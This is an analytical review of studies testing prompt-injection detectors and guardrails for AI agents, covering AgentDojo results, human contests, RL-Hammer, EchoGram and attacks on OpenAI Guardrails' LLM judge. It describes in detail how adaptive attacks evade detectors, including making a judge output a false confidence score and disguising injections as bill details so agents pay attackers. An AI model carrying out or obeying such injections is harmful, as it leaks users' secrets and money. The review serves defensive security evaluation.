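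Each query runs the guarded agent once, and the limit is 800 queries per scenario. The reported success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one text worked, whereas the 0.8% in Microsoft's email contest was the share of all emails sent by contestants that succeeded.

The method suits an attacker who can test texts on a close copy of the target system until one works, then send that one. Agents don't respond identically every time, so a text that worked once in testing may fail against the real target.

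### Results with and without a detector

In the table, the static attack is the injection text that comes with AgentDojo. The median number of queries covers only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Detector | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | Utility | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
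| Protect AI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% | 81 | 42% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% | 76 | 61% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

PIGuard was the hardest detector to beat with both agents and with the two other protected models, Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign. On those two models, the search succeeded against PIGuard 61% and 64% of the time, compared with 82% to 99% against the other three detectors.

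Changing the protected model reduced the automated search's success rate more than adding most of the detectors did. With no detector, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini lowered it by 25 percentage points. Adding Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard or Model Armor to Gemini lowered it by 6 to 10 points.

The detectors usually made the search take longer, but not long enough to deter anyone. A median of 22 queries is roughly what a 3% chance of success per attempt would produce. The search tried encodings, other languages and fake system logs, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. Many of the successful examples they print present the injected task as a routine administrative step required before the agent can answer the user. Like the winning entries in Microsoft's email contest, these examples are hard to tell from ordinary office correspondence.

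With 80 scenarios, a rate near 70% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The difference between 90% and 94% is therefore negligible, but PIGuard's lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably real. The team ran the search once per scenario and noted that results vary a lot between runs. Several runs per scenario would probably have raised the success rates, including those against PIGuard.

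With GPT-5 Mini, attacks succeeded 81% of the time against Protect AI's detector and 75% of the time without a detector, but the two figures cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that the detector helped the attacker. In some scenarios the attacker wanted the agent to pass on a secret, and Protect AI's detector mistook the secret for an attack and removed it. No injection could succeed there, so Nasr and colleagues excluded those tasks, for this detector only. This is understandable, because the detector hadn't recognised any injection. But a customer would still have been safe from those attacks, so the published rates make Protect AI's detector look somewhat worse than it was in use.

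### What the static attack adds

AgentDojo's static attack is a message, written as if it came from the user, that politely asks the assistant to do something else before the main task. Prompt Guard only reduced the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 26%, a difference of about three scenarios, while PIGuard stopped the attack every time.

Adaptation therefore explains most of PIGuard's failures, but Prompt Guard was already failing without it. With Prompt Guard, the search raised the success rate by 68 points, from 26% to 94%. With no detector, it raised the rate by 70 points, so nearly all of the improvement against Prompt Guard must have come from finding texts that worked on the model, which the attacker would have needed anyway. Against PIGuard, the rate rose from 0% to 71%, and every success required a text that PIGuard classified differently from the static attack.

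Prompt Guard fails partly because version 2 is meant to flag explicit overrides, and a polite request to do one thing before another arguably isn't one.

With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a detector. A vendor who ran only that test could have reported that its product allowed no successful attacks, even if the product had no effect. The automated search succeeded in 49% to 81% of scenarios with the same agent.

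Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are a "useful—but limited" part of a defence because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attackers. Their figures support this better for some products than for others. An unsophisticated attacker might well copy a public template such as AgentDojo's. PIGuard cut that template's success rate against Gemini to zero and Protect AI's detector halved it, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor made almost no difference. This is only one template, though, and Prompt Guard would probably do much better against a crude order to ignore all previous instructions.

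### The cost in completed tasks

The two detectors that best stopped the static attack, Protect AI's and PIGuard, also caused the largest drop in the ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues measured utility on the full benchmark, and their percentages fit a total of 97 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 72 of them without a detector, 38 with either of those two detectors, 57 with Model Armor, and 70 with Prompt Guard.

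Differences of a few tasks are probably due to chance. GPT-5 Mini completed five more tasks with Prompt Guard than without it, though a detector has no obvious way to help an agent with harmless work. A loss of 34 tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

PIGuard's result is surprising because Li and Liu built it to avoid false alarms, and in their paper's title they promise to mitigate "overdefense for free". But the data an agent reads is harder to classify than the harmless sentences in their benchmark, because it includes to-do lists, bills and messages from colleagues, which contain real instructions that the user may want the agent to follow.

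False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent needs five pieces of data, losing any one ruins the task, and the detector wrongly removes each with probability f, then the task survives with probability (1 − f)⁵. A false positive rate of 12% would then reduce utility from 74% to 39%. The number five is invented, but the calculation shows how a seemingly tolerable error rate can nearly halve the work an agent gets done.

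Removing so much text also blocks attacks. If a detector deletes a calendar entry whether or not it contains an injection, no injection in that entry can succeed, however well written. This may explain some of the 29% of scenarios in which no attack got past PIGuard. For a similar reason, Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more protective detectors would keep their advantage once a customer had adjusted them to an acceptable false positive rate.

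### The human contest

The paper also describes a contest with $20,000 in prizes where people wrote injections by hand for 40 challenges. Contestants typed their text into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. The organisers hid the names of the models and didn't tell contestants that a defence might be in place. Each challenge was beaten by at least one contestant.

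The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The contestants as a group succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

For Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's v2, the organisers ran the same challenge with and without the detector. The percentages are shares of all submissions.

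| Detector | Protected model | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Command A Reasoning | 5.4% | 12.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0.6% | 1.0% |
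| Protect AI v2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Protect AI v2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Protect AI v2 | Gemini 2.5 | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Protect AI v2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Protect AI v2 | GPT-5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Protect AI v2 | GPT-5, medium effort | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attempts succeeded more often with the detector in nine of the twelve comparisons and less often in one. If the detectors had no effect and each of those ten changes were a coin flip, at least nine would be increases about 1% of the time. But the changes aren't independent, since they come from only two pairs of tasks and partly from the same people.

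A detector that deletes only part of an injection might make an attack easier by removing the suspicious part and leaving the request. A possible example comes from a later benchmark, *AutoDojo*, in which Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set up Protect AI's detector to delete flagged sentences one at a time. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the static attack then worked in 2.8% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a detector, or about 11 cases instead of 1. This can't be the main explanation for Prompt Guard, however. That detector hardly affected the agent's utility and let most of the static attack through, so it was probably deleting very little.

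The way people took part is a more likely cause. Both versions of a challenge used the same pair of tasks, so anyone who solved the undefended version first had a text to try on the defended one. The scoring also rewarded short texts, because a success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. Contestants who had found a working text had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, and each one that worked added to the success rate. The rate would also rise if the contestants who worked on the defended version happened to be more skilled.

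The contest's results for other defences support this explanation. With Spotlighting, which blocks nothing, success per attempt also rose for four of the six models, in one case from 28.8% to 43.7%. MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls, lowered the rate for five of the six, so a strong defence could affect the contest's results. The two detectors evidently gave too little protection to outweigh differences in who took part and how much practice they had.

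### An attacker who sees only success or failure

The automated search received the detector's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have. Model Armor, for instance, has three confidence levels that customers can use as thresholds, but someone who plants text on a web page wouldn't normally see its results. The human contestants worked without scores, but they could watch the agent's reasoning.

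Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. It received only the number of times an injection had worked, not which defence was in place or what the user had asked for. The same injection had to work for several user requests. Over six rounds, a language model analysed the earlier attempts, proposed reasons why they had failed and wrote a new one. The team tested 389 combinations of user task and injected task from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites.

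With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, which had again stopped every static attack. It succeeded 15.4% of the time against Protect AI's detector and 49.4% against Prompt Guard. Without a detector, the rate was 52.4%.

When the researchers showed the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. According to Ma and colleagues, an attacker that knew the filter was catching its texts concentrated on evasion and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to obey. Biswas and the organisers of the email contest had seen the same trade-off. Access to scores may still help over hundreds of queries, but attackers can beat PIGuard without it, and in a short search it can lower their success rate.

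The 28.0% is far below the 71% that the longer search achieved because Ma and colleagues' attack was fairly weak, not because PIGuard had improved. They used a much smaller budget, and their rules barred the attacker from submitting any known attack unchanged. Even without a detector, their adaptive injections worked slightly less often than the static ones, at 52.4% against 58.6%.

PIGuard did worse than Protect AI's detector in this test, the reverse of the earlier result. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. The attack beat PIGuard in 56.3% of the banking cases, 15.2% of the Slack cases and 8.6% of the travel cases. About 81 of the attack's 109 successes against PIGuard came from banking, the suite that Nasr and colleagues had left out. In the Slack suite, which both teams used, PIGuard still did better than Protect AI's detector, with the attack succeeding in 15.2% of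 cases against 22.9%.

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static attack adds a block of text addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it. The adaptive version looks like part of the bill and gives the attacker's account as the place to send the money. No sentence in it reads as an order to the assistant, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker. A classifier that sees only the text cannot determine whose account number belongs on the bill.

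This weakness was greatest when users left decisions to the agent. Ma and colleagues divided the requests by how much the user had specified. Against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user gave every detail and 31.1% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount or recipient. The rate was 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required, although this group had only 24 cases. The safest requests are also the ones for which an agent is least useful, because people use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out.

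With GPT-4o-mini, the fixed injection succeeded 54.2% of the time with Prompt Guard and 58.6% without it. In Meta's own AgentDojo trial, Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, far more than either Ma and colleagues or Nasr and colleagues found. Meta may have used a lower threshold or different injection texts.

### Newer protected models

Models have become harder to manipulate since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini came out in 2025. Ma and colleagues included several newer models, and the table gives the success rates of their adaptive attack.

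| Detector | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 34.7% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 49.4% | 30.1% | 5.1% | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.4% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

A detector prevents fewer attacks as the model it protects improves, but the loss of utility stays large. With Claude Haiku 4.5, PIGuard reduced successful attacks from about seven in 389 to three, but it also reduced utility from 70.2% to 47.4%. Across the five models, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector each reduced utility by between 19 and 44 percentage points. Few companies would accept that loss to stop a handful of attacks, though they might for an agent that can move large sums of money.

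Using a stronger model does little to reduce the loss in task completion that PIGuard causes. DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its tasks without a detector and 54.4% with PIGuard, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Utility fell further on AgentDyn, a second benchmark whose tasks in coding, shopping and everyday assistance are more open-ended. PIGuard reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 25.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 5.0%. With Protect AI's detector, each agent completed one task in 60. Adaptive attacks still got through both detectors, at rates between 8.6% and 19.1%. Deleting each flagged sentence may be a harsh way to use a classifier, and a company could set a higher threshold or ask the user about doubtful cases.

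A large model isn't necessarily resistant either. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the same attack on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The attack succeeded 33.0% of the time with PIGuard and 19.5% with Protect AI's detector, more often than with GPT-4o-mini in the same experiment.

In the most recent test, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind replaced the single search with up to 16 AI agents that share notes and copy one another's best ideas. Three of them had also worked on the 2025 study. They tested a version of the attack on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios from that study, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the protected model and all the external defences included in Google's hosted service. The attack succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 queries. In 2025, the search got past Model Armor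 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90% of scenarios with a median of 22 queries, so it succeeded in about 45% of scenarios within 22 queries.

That is a large improvement for the defender, but it can't be credited to a detector because the protected model, the attacking model and the surrounding defences had all changed, and the researchers didn't test any detector separately. They also report that their attack is hard to compare with earlier ones because so few teams release working code.

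Kurakin and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the improvement may not last. They wrote 100 new scenarios in which the injected task was harmless but unrelated to the user's request, and switched off Google's outside defences. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, no attack worked within 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% by the end of the search. They conclude that companies shouldn't rely on training the model alone and should combine several layers of defence.

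### What the makers changed

Google markets Model Armor on Google Cloud's *Model Armor* product page as a service that blocks "sophisticated prompt injection and jailbreaking techniques". But in Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, it recommends that customers start the injection filter at the medium threshold and raise it if they get too many false alarms. Google also warns them to be careful with the most sensitive setting, which flags even slight signs of an attack. The service examines each message without the conversation history and doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64.

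Google has updated the injection filter several times since the study. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, an update in March 2026 reduced false alarms and missed attacks. Version 3, released in May, was meant to reduce false alarms significantly and improve detection. Version 4 followed in September. In October, Google improved protection for emails, documents and other files from Workspace, its office software. AgentDojo's injections are hidden in similar material.

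Google doesn't mention the study in these notes or publish detection rates for the new versions. The notes' emphasis on false alarms is consistent with the 15 points of utility that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost with Model Armor. The 90% success rate applies to the 2025 product, and Google plans to retire versions 1 and 2 in nearly all regions on 17 December 2026. The published record doesn't show how version 4 would do against the same search.

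Protect AI's detector no longer has a maintainer, so a repair is unlikely. By contrast, two of PIGuard's four creators, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, later co-wrote both *AutoDojo* and *ROPE*. They and their co-authors think it would be worthwhile to train a detector on the new injections, but expect that an attacker could rerun the search against the improved detector and find whatever it still missed. They put more trust in defences such as their own system, *ROPE*, which tracks where the details of an action came from and can block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document.

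## Outside tests of Lakera Guard and OpenAI Guardrails

Google's Model Armor has faced at least one adaptive search with published success rates, but researchers don't appear to have published anything similar for Lakera Guard, another closed commercial service. The outside evidence on Lakera Guard comes from static tests and from one new attack, ContextLure, whose designers tried it against Lakera without adapting it to the service. OpenAI released its Guardrails toolkit on 6 October 2025. The security company HiddenLayer adapted an attack to it within four days, but published only individual examples and no success rate.

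### Lakera's figures and Lakera's benchmark

On its product page *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, Lakera reports a score of 97.7% on PINT, its Prompt Injection Test, and a false positive rate of 0.16%, or 16 false alarms per 10,000 harmless texts. Lakera doesn't state which texts it used.

PINT contains 3,007 English texts, including injections, jailbreaks, chat messages, public documents and harmless texts that resemble attacks. On the leaderboard that Lakera (2024) published with it, Lakera Guard came first with 98.1%. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 92.8%, Protect AI's second detector 91.6%, Prompt Guard 1 90.4% and Azure Prompt Shields 84.3%. Some of these comparisons are weak because Lakera tested Azure on 5 April 2024, eight days after Microsoft launched Prompt Shields in preview, and counted only Prompt Guard's jailbreak label.

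Lakera designed the benchmark and keeps its texts private so that developers can't train on them. It also promises never to train Guard directly on them. Researchers can ask for access. The GitHub page of Prompt Shield, a small British project and not the Microsoft service, now lists the original benchmark under the account of Check Point, which owns Lakera.

PINT isn't neutral, even though its secrecy protects it from overfitting. Some of its attacks come from a Lakera database that the company also uses to build Guard. The database includes entries from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Guard could therefore have been trained on attacks similar in style to PINT's, even if not on the same texts, which would give it an advantage over Microsoft's and Meta's classifiers.

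A single score also doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. Suppose the PINT score is the average of the accuracy on attacks and the accuracy on harmless texts, and the 0.16% false positive rate comes from the same data. A score of 97.7% would then mean that Guard caught about 95.6% of the attacks and missed 4.4%, which is good for a static test but less impressive than the overall score suggests.

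Lakera also claims that Guard "continuously learns" from more than 100,000 new attack samples a day. This is plausible given how many people play Gandalf, but the number of samples doesn't show how much the detector improves. When Microsoft updated Prompt Shields during its email contest, the detector improved only slightly.

### Independent comparisons

Li and Liu included Lakera Guard in their October 2024 tests. They found that it rarely flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "ignore", which most open detectors handled badly, but called its accuracy on malicious texts "suboptimal".

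A later comparison, *BELLS-O* (2026), found almost the reverse. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom works for a company that sells detectors, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On two public injection datasets, Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks, the highest rate of any system, and flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts. Many customers would prefer PIGuard's result, although PIGuard caused agents to fail many legitimate tasks on AgentDojo.

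Lakera's results look worse on jailbreaks, where it caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests. However, Waibl and colleagues had put the harmless requests into the same disguises as the attacks, such as Base64 encoding or an elaborate role-play, and labelled them by intent rather than form. A company that wants to block any disguised request would count many of these alarms as correct. But the disguises also include translation into less common languages, and a filter that flags those would turn away real users.

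Both results come from Lakera's default policy. In its guide for evaluators, Lakera advises against testing with that policy because it is the strictest. Customers can choose from four sensitivity levels, and Lakera suggests starting with a lenient one. It expects a false positive rate of about 0.1% on a customer's own data after adjustment. It attributes many false alarms to developers who send system instructions labelled as user messages.

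The 14.4% false positive rate is therefore probably higher than a customer with a well-configured Guard would see. But a more lenient policy would also catch fewer attacks. The 95.6% detection rate comes from the strictest policy and the 0.1% false positive rate from a lenient one, so the two shouldn't be combined. *BELLS-O* doesn't show how many attacks Guard catches at the lower false positive rate.

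The guide is the closest Lakera has come to responding to these results, but it gives general advice and doesn't mention any specific study or bypass.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) compares a rival detector with Lakera's but adds little new evidence about Lakera, because it takes Lakera's scores from earlier publications. Goehausen and Sousa work for Constellation Network, which makes the rival detector. On each dataset, they adjusted their detector's threshold to match Lakera's published false positive rate. They assumed a rate of 1% for three sets of attacks that had no published rate. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same texts used for scoring slightly inflates their detector's results.

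### ContextLure and the user's own conversation

These comparisons measure only detection. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests Lakera Guard in front of an agent and records whether the attack succeeds. The attacker can read an ordinary conversation between a user and the agent, perhaps through a malicious plugin, but can't change it. Later, the attacker can place one message in something the agent reads, such as a web page or email.

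A program searches the conversation for facts that might help the attack, such as a deadline, a colleague's role or a failed bank transfer. It picks one and writes a message that uses it to justify the action the attacker wants. For example, a failed transfer becomes the reason to send money to a new account. The transfer did fail, and the agent can find that in the conversation, but the user never authorised the new payment. The program can also rewrite the message to make the action sound urgent or important.

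The table shows the two parts of the method separately. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, and the second is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack.

| Attack | No defence | Lakera Guard | "PI detector" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default attack | 24.6% / 24.7% | 3.1% / 35.0% | 1.9% / 36.0% |
| Conversation facts only | 29.5% / 26.0% | 8.0% / 24.6% | 2.1% / 23.0% |
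| Rewriting only | 38.0% / 14.0% | 18.9% / 24.9% | 4.6% / 16.3% |
| Both | 44.6% / 18.5% | 16.5% / 19.6% | 6.2% / 28.2% |

Lakera Guard lowered the default attack's success rate by 87%, but the full method's by only 63%. Most of the attacker's gain against Lakera came from the rewriting. Adding facts from the conversation, the study's main idea, didn't increase the success rate further.

Han and colleagues don't identify the "PI detector", which did better than Lakera against every version. AgentDojo comes with a detector of that name built on Protect AI's second model, so they may have used that one. If so, its result is surprising, because Nasr and colleagues' search often beat Protect AI's model.

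The paper doesn't give confidence intervals or the number of cases behind each figure. If each figure came from 100 cases, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way for the 16.5% and about 5 for the 6.2%. The gap between the two detectors would then be just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance, but with 50 cases per figure it would be too small.

The figures for legitimate tasks are even harder to interpret. Without a defence, the agent completed only 18.5% of them under the strongest attack, compared with 67.4% for an agent under attack in the paper's main experiment. With Lakera Guard, the rate rose to 19.6%, but the detector could still have caused false alarms, because removing injections that would have distracted the agent can raise the rate. Han and colleagues' abstract gives 67.4% as the attack's success rate on AgentDojo, probably by mistake, since their results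 table lists 33.8% as the success rate and 67.4% as the share of legitimate tasks completed.

The attack wasn't adapted to Lakera Guard. The program wrote one message per case without using the detector's verdict, and Han and colleagues analysed the agents' stated reasons for refusing only after the attacks had run. The 16.5% figure measures how Lakera Guard handled an unfamiliar style of attack, and an attacker who could revise rejected messages would probably do better.

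### An attacker trained to avoid detection

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Meta, show in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* how much adaptation can strengthen an attack, although they didn't test Lakera. Their method, RL-Hammer, uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections, rewarding it for the ones that work.

For each goal, such as unlocking a front door, the attacking model writes eight injections. A program tries each one on the protected model and gives it a reward r of 1 if the model carries out the action, and 0 otherwise. The training then compares each result with the rest of its group:

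Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of the eight work, they get a value of about 1.7 and the six failures get about −0.6, so the attacking model learns to write more like the two. If all eight fail, it has no difference to learn from. This is a serious problem against well-defended models, where nearly every attempt fails at first. Wen and colleagues solved it by training the attacking model against an easily fooled model at the same time, so that tricks learned there could later work on the harder one.

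They then checked whether detectors would catch the injections. The last column gives the success rate with no detector in place.

| Attack | Caught by Prompt Guard 2 | Caught by Protect AI v2 | Caught by LLM judge | Success against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fixed attack | 100% | 98% | 100% | 46% |
| RL-Hammer | 16% | 17% | 85% | 100% |
| RL-Hammer, also rewarded for fooling the judge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

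The judge was GPT-4o-mini, instructed to look for injections. It would have limited the attacker's end-to-end success rate to 15% before the attacker trained against it, but the rate was 97% afterwards. A fourth detector, which looks for unnatural text, caught none of RL-Hammer's injections in either version because they read like ordinary English.

The protected model was probably Llama 3.1 8B, because the success rates of the fixed attacks match those for that model elsewhere in the paper. Llama 3.1 8B is small and easy to mislead, but other models were also vulnerable when no detector protected them. RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, though these rates don't show how often it could fool both a judge and GPT-5 at once.

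To train the model, the attacker submits about 99,000 texts (eight injections for each of 310 goals, over 40 rounds). A service such as Lakera could notice that many hostile requests from one customer. But the attacker might not need to train against the target, because rewarding the model for fooling the judge also reduced detection by Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector to zero. Nobody has reported whether such injections would also get past Lakera Guard.

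RL-Hammer also tends to converge on a single template, placing the same sentences around any request. This makes a successful attack easy to reuse, but it gives vendors an obvious pattern to train on. A service that retrains often could have an advantage over an open detector that its maker no longer updates.

### OpenAI's language model judge

OpenAI Guardrails is a set of checks that developers can place around a model. Some are ordinary programs, such as a filter for web addresses, but the checks for jailbreaks and injections use a language model to judge the text. The injection check examines only an agent's tool calls and their results, to see whether they fit the user's request. The language model outputs a score for its confidence that something is wrong, and the software blocks the text if the score reaches a set threshold.

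McCauley and Schulz (2025) of HiddenLayer tested both checks in *Same Model, Different Hat*, using OpenAI's recommended settings of GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a threshold of 0.7. The judge first blocked a known jailbreak with 95% confidence. They then added text that misled the judge about how to score the prompt. Its confidence score fell just below the threshold, so the prompt passed, and the protected model produced the harmful instructions.

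McCauley and Schulz confirmed the cause by lowering the threshold to 0.6. The software then blocked the same prompt, which showed that the judge was still returning the false number the attackers had supplied.

The second test was an indirect injection. A user asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained instructions for the agent to send a secret from the conversation to an outside address. The judge blocked the original page with 95% confidence but allowed a version with similar misleading text, and the agent tried to send the secret.

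These attacks work because the judge has the same weakness as the model it protects. It receives its instructions and the suspicious text together, and it can treat part of the text as instructions. The judge also writes its confidence score as part of its output, so an attacker can instruct it to write a particular number. In a classifier such as Prompt Guard, the final layer calculates the score, so an attacker can influence it but can't set it with an instruction.

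Using similar models as the judge and the protected model can also make them fail on the same texts. Suppose texts of some type fool the judge 20% of the time and the protected model 30% of the time. Both would fail on 6% of these texts if the failures were independent, but on 20% if every text that fooled the judge also fooled the protected model. Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) similarly explains the bypass as one kind of attack that fools both models.

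McCauley and Schulz's two demonstrations don't establish their stronger claim that a judge must be vulnerable whenever the base model is, because they tried only one judge and report no success rate. The judge in Microsoft's email contest caught nearly every attack in the organisers' rerun. Together with Wen and colleagues' results, this suggests that a judge can be very good at detecting attacks written for other targets and still fail against attacks written for it. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it benefits from its conclusion that companies need independent protection.

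McCauley and Schulz don't report a response from OpenAI or say whether they contacted the company before publishing. OpenAI publishes the judge's instructions on GitHub. This helps attackers, but it also lets other researchers repeat the test, at least while OpenAI offers the same model.

### EchoGram and short strings that change a verdict

A month later, *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025) described another HiddenLayer attack, which works on classifiers as well as judges. It looks for short strings that change a detector's verdict when added to a prompt. Such strings exist because developers often collect harmless and hostile training examples from different places. If a phrase is common in the harmless examples and rare in the hostile ones, the detector may learn to treat it as a sign of safety.

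An attacker who has a guess about which public datasets a developer used can compare them to find such phrases. If the detector is open, the attacker can instead try every entry in its tokenizer's vocabulary. Schulz and Yeung then add each candidate to 100 prompts, count how many verdicts change, and combine the strings that change the most.

HiddenLayer shows examples of the attack working on an old version of its own classifier, an unnamed commercial classifier, and Qwen3Guard, an open model that detects harmful content. It also made an open injection detector flag harmless questions, a technique an attacker could use to overwhelm a security team with false alarms. The strings that the attack adds are mostly meaningless, so the protected model can ignore them and follow the original injection. One example worked on GPT-4o. If this holds more generally, attackers can evade a classifier without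 the usual loss of effectiveness.

Schulz and Yeung don't name Lakera Guard or OpenAI Guardrails as targets. They also don't name the commercial classifier they attacked, so its customers can't tell whether they are affected or whether the maker has fixed the problem. They give no overall success rates. They suggest that one string could work on several companies' products because the companies train on similar data, but they show transfer only between two sizes of Qwen3Guard.

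### Testing a service from outside

Testers of closed services often see only whether a text was flagged. According to API Evangelist, Lakera has one interface that returns this verdict from Guard and another that returns a rough confidence level from L1 to L5. An attacker with an account could use those levels to tell whether an edit had helped, although many small improvements wouldn't change the level. A verdict alone can also be enough. Hackett and colleagues showed this in attacks on Azure by using an open detector to choose which words to change.

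A hosted detector can also change between tests. *Lakera Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes an option that makes the service return its model version. Han and colleagues report neither the version nor the policy they used, so their 16.5% is hard to compare with later results, and a customer can't tell whether it applies to the current product.

Once a vendor replaces the old version, outsiders can't repeat the original attack on it. They can send the same texts to the new version, but if those texts fail, the vendor may have fixed the underlying weakness or only trained on the published examples. Finding out which requires new attacks of the same kind, and ideally the old version for comparison. Anyone can download both versions of Prompt Guard and run that test, but for Azure Prompt Shields, Mindgard had to rely on Microsoft's statement that it had deployed stronger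 mitigations.

Keeping a detector closed may hinder evaluators more than attackers. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained an open model to imitate the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only their visible responses, concentrating on prompts where the copy and the original disagreed. The copies matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time, for less than $85 in fees. The team imitated whole chat services, in which the model itself may be responsible for many refusals, and didn't try Lakera Guard. If the method also works on a separate detector, an attacker could practise on the copy without sending the vendor thousands of suspicious requests. An evaluator would still have to test the original, because the copy's errors would make its evasion rate an unreliable estimate for the real product.

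## DataSentinel and other detectors tested by their own designers

Anyone can download DataSentinel, so other researchers could attack the same detector that its designers had tested. Liu, Jia and colleagues reported in *DataSentinel* (April 2025) that the detector caught almost all injections, including most of those written to evade it. By October, two outside teams had evaded it in most or all of their attempts.

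### A detector built to be hijacked

DataSentinel is a form of known-answer detection, an idea that Liu and colleagues trace to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. The detector gives a language model a secret key, a random seven-letter string, and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the suspect text that follows. It labels the text clean if the model's output contains the key and flags it if the key is missing, as happens when the model follows an instruction in the text instead.

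With an ordinary model in this role, the method flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of one strong type of attack. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detecting model, Mistral-7B, to be easier to hijack. They set up the training as a game between the detector and an attacker:

min over g { avg ( max over x′ [ −ℓ(k, g(d + x′)) − α·ℓ(y, f(t + x′)) ] ) + β · avg ℓ(k, g(d + x)) }

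Here g is the detecting model and f is the protected model. The detecting model receives d, an instruction to repeat the key k, and the protected model receives t, the user's instruction. The text x is clean, x′ is the same text with an injection, and y is the response the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the desired one. The weights α and β were both 1.

In the inner part, the attacker looks for a text x′ that makes both losses small, so that the detecting model repeats the key and the protected model does what the attacker wants. In the outer part, the defender adjusts g so that the detecting model repeats the key when the text is clean but not when it contains an injection.

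Nobody can solve this exactly, because there are too many possible texts. Liu and colleagues approximated it in three rounds. In each round, they used a gradient-guided search for ten steps to improve a short string placed before the injected instruction, then trained the detecting model on the result for 500 steps. All 500 training tasks used the same instruction, to summarise a short text. The training took about three hours on one graphics card and cost $0.90.

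Liu and colleagues then tested DataSentinel against nine existing attacks, using 35,700 contaminated texts. It flagged at most 1% of clean texts for any type of task, and its miss rate never exceeded 7%.

### The attacks its designers tried

The designers also wrote three adaptive attacks. The injected task in all three was sentiment analysis (labelling a sentence as positive or negative), which is harmless but easy to check.

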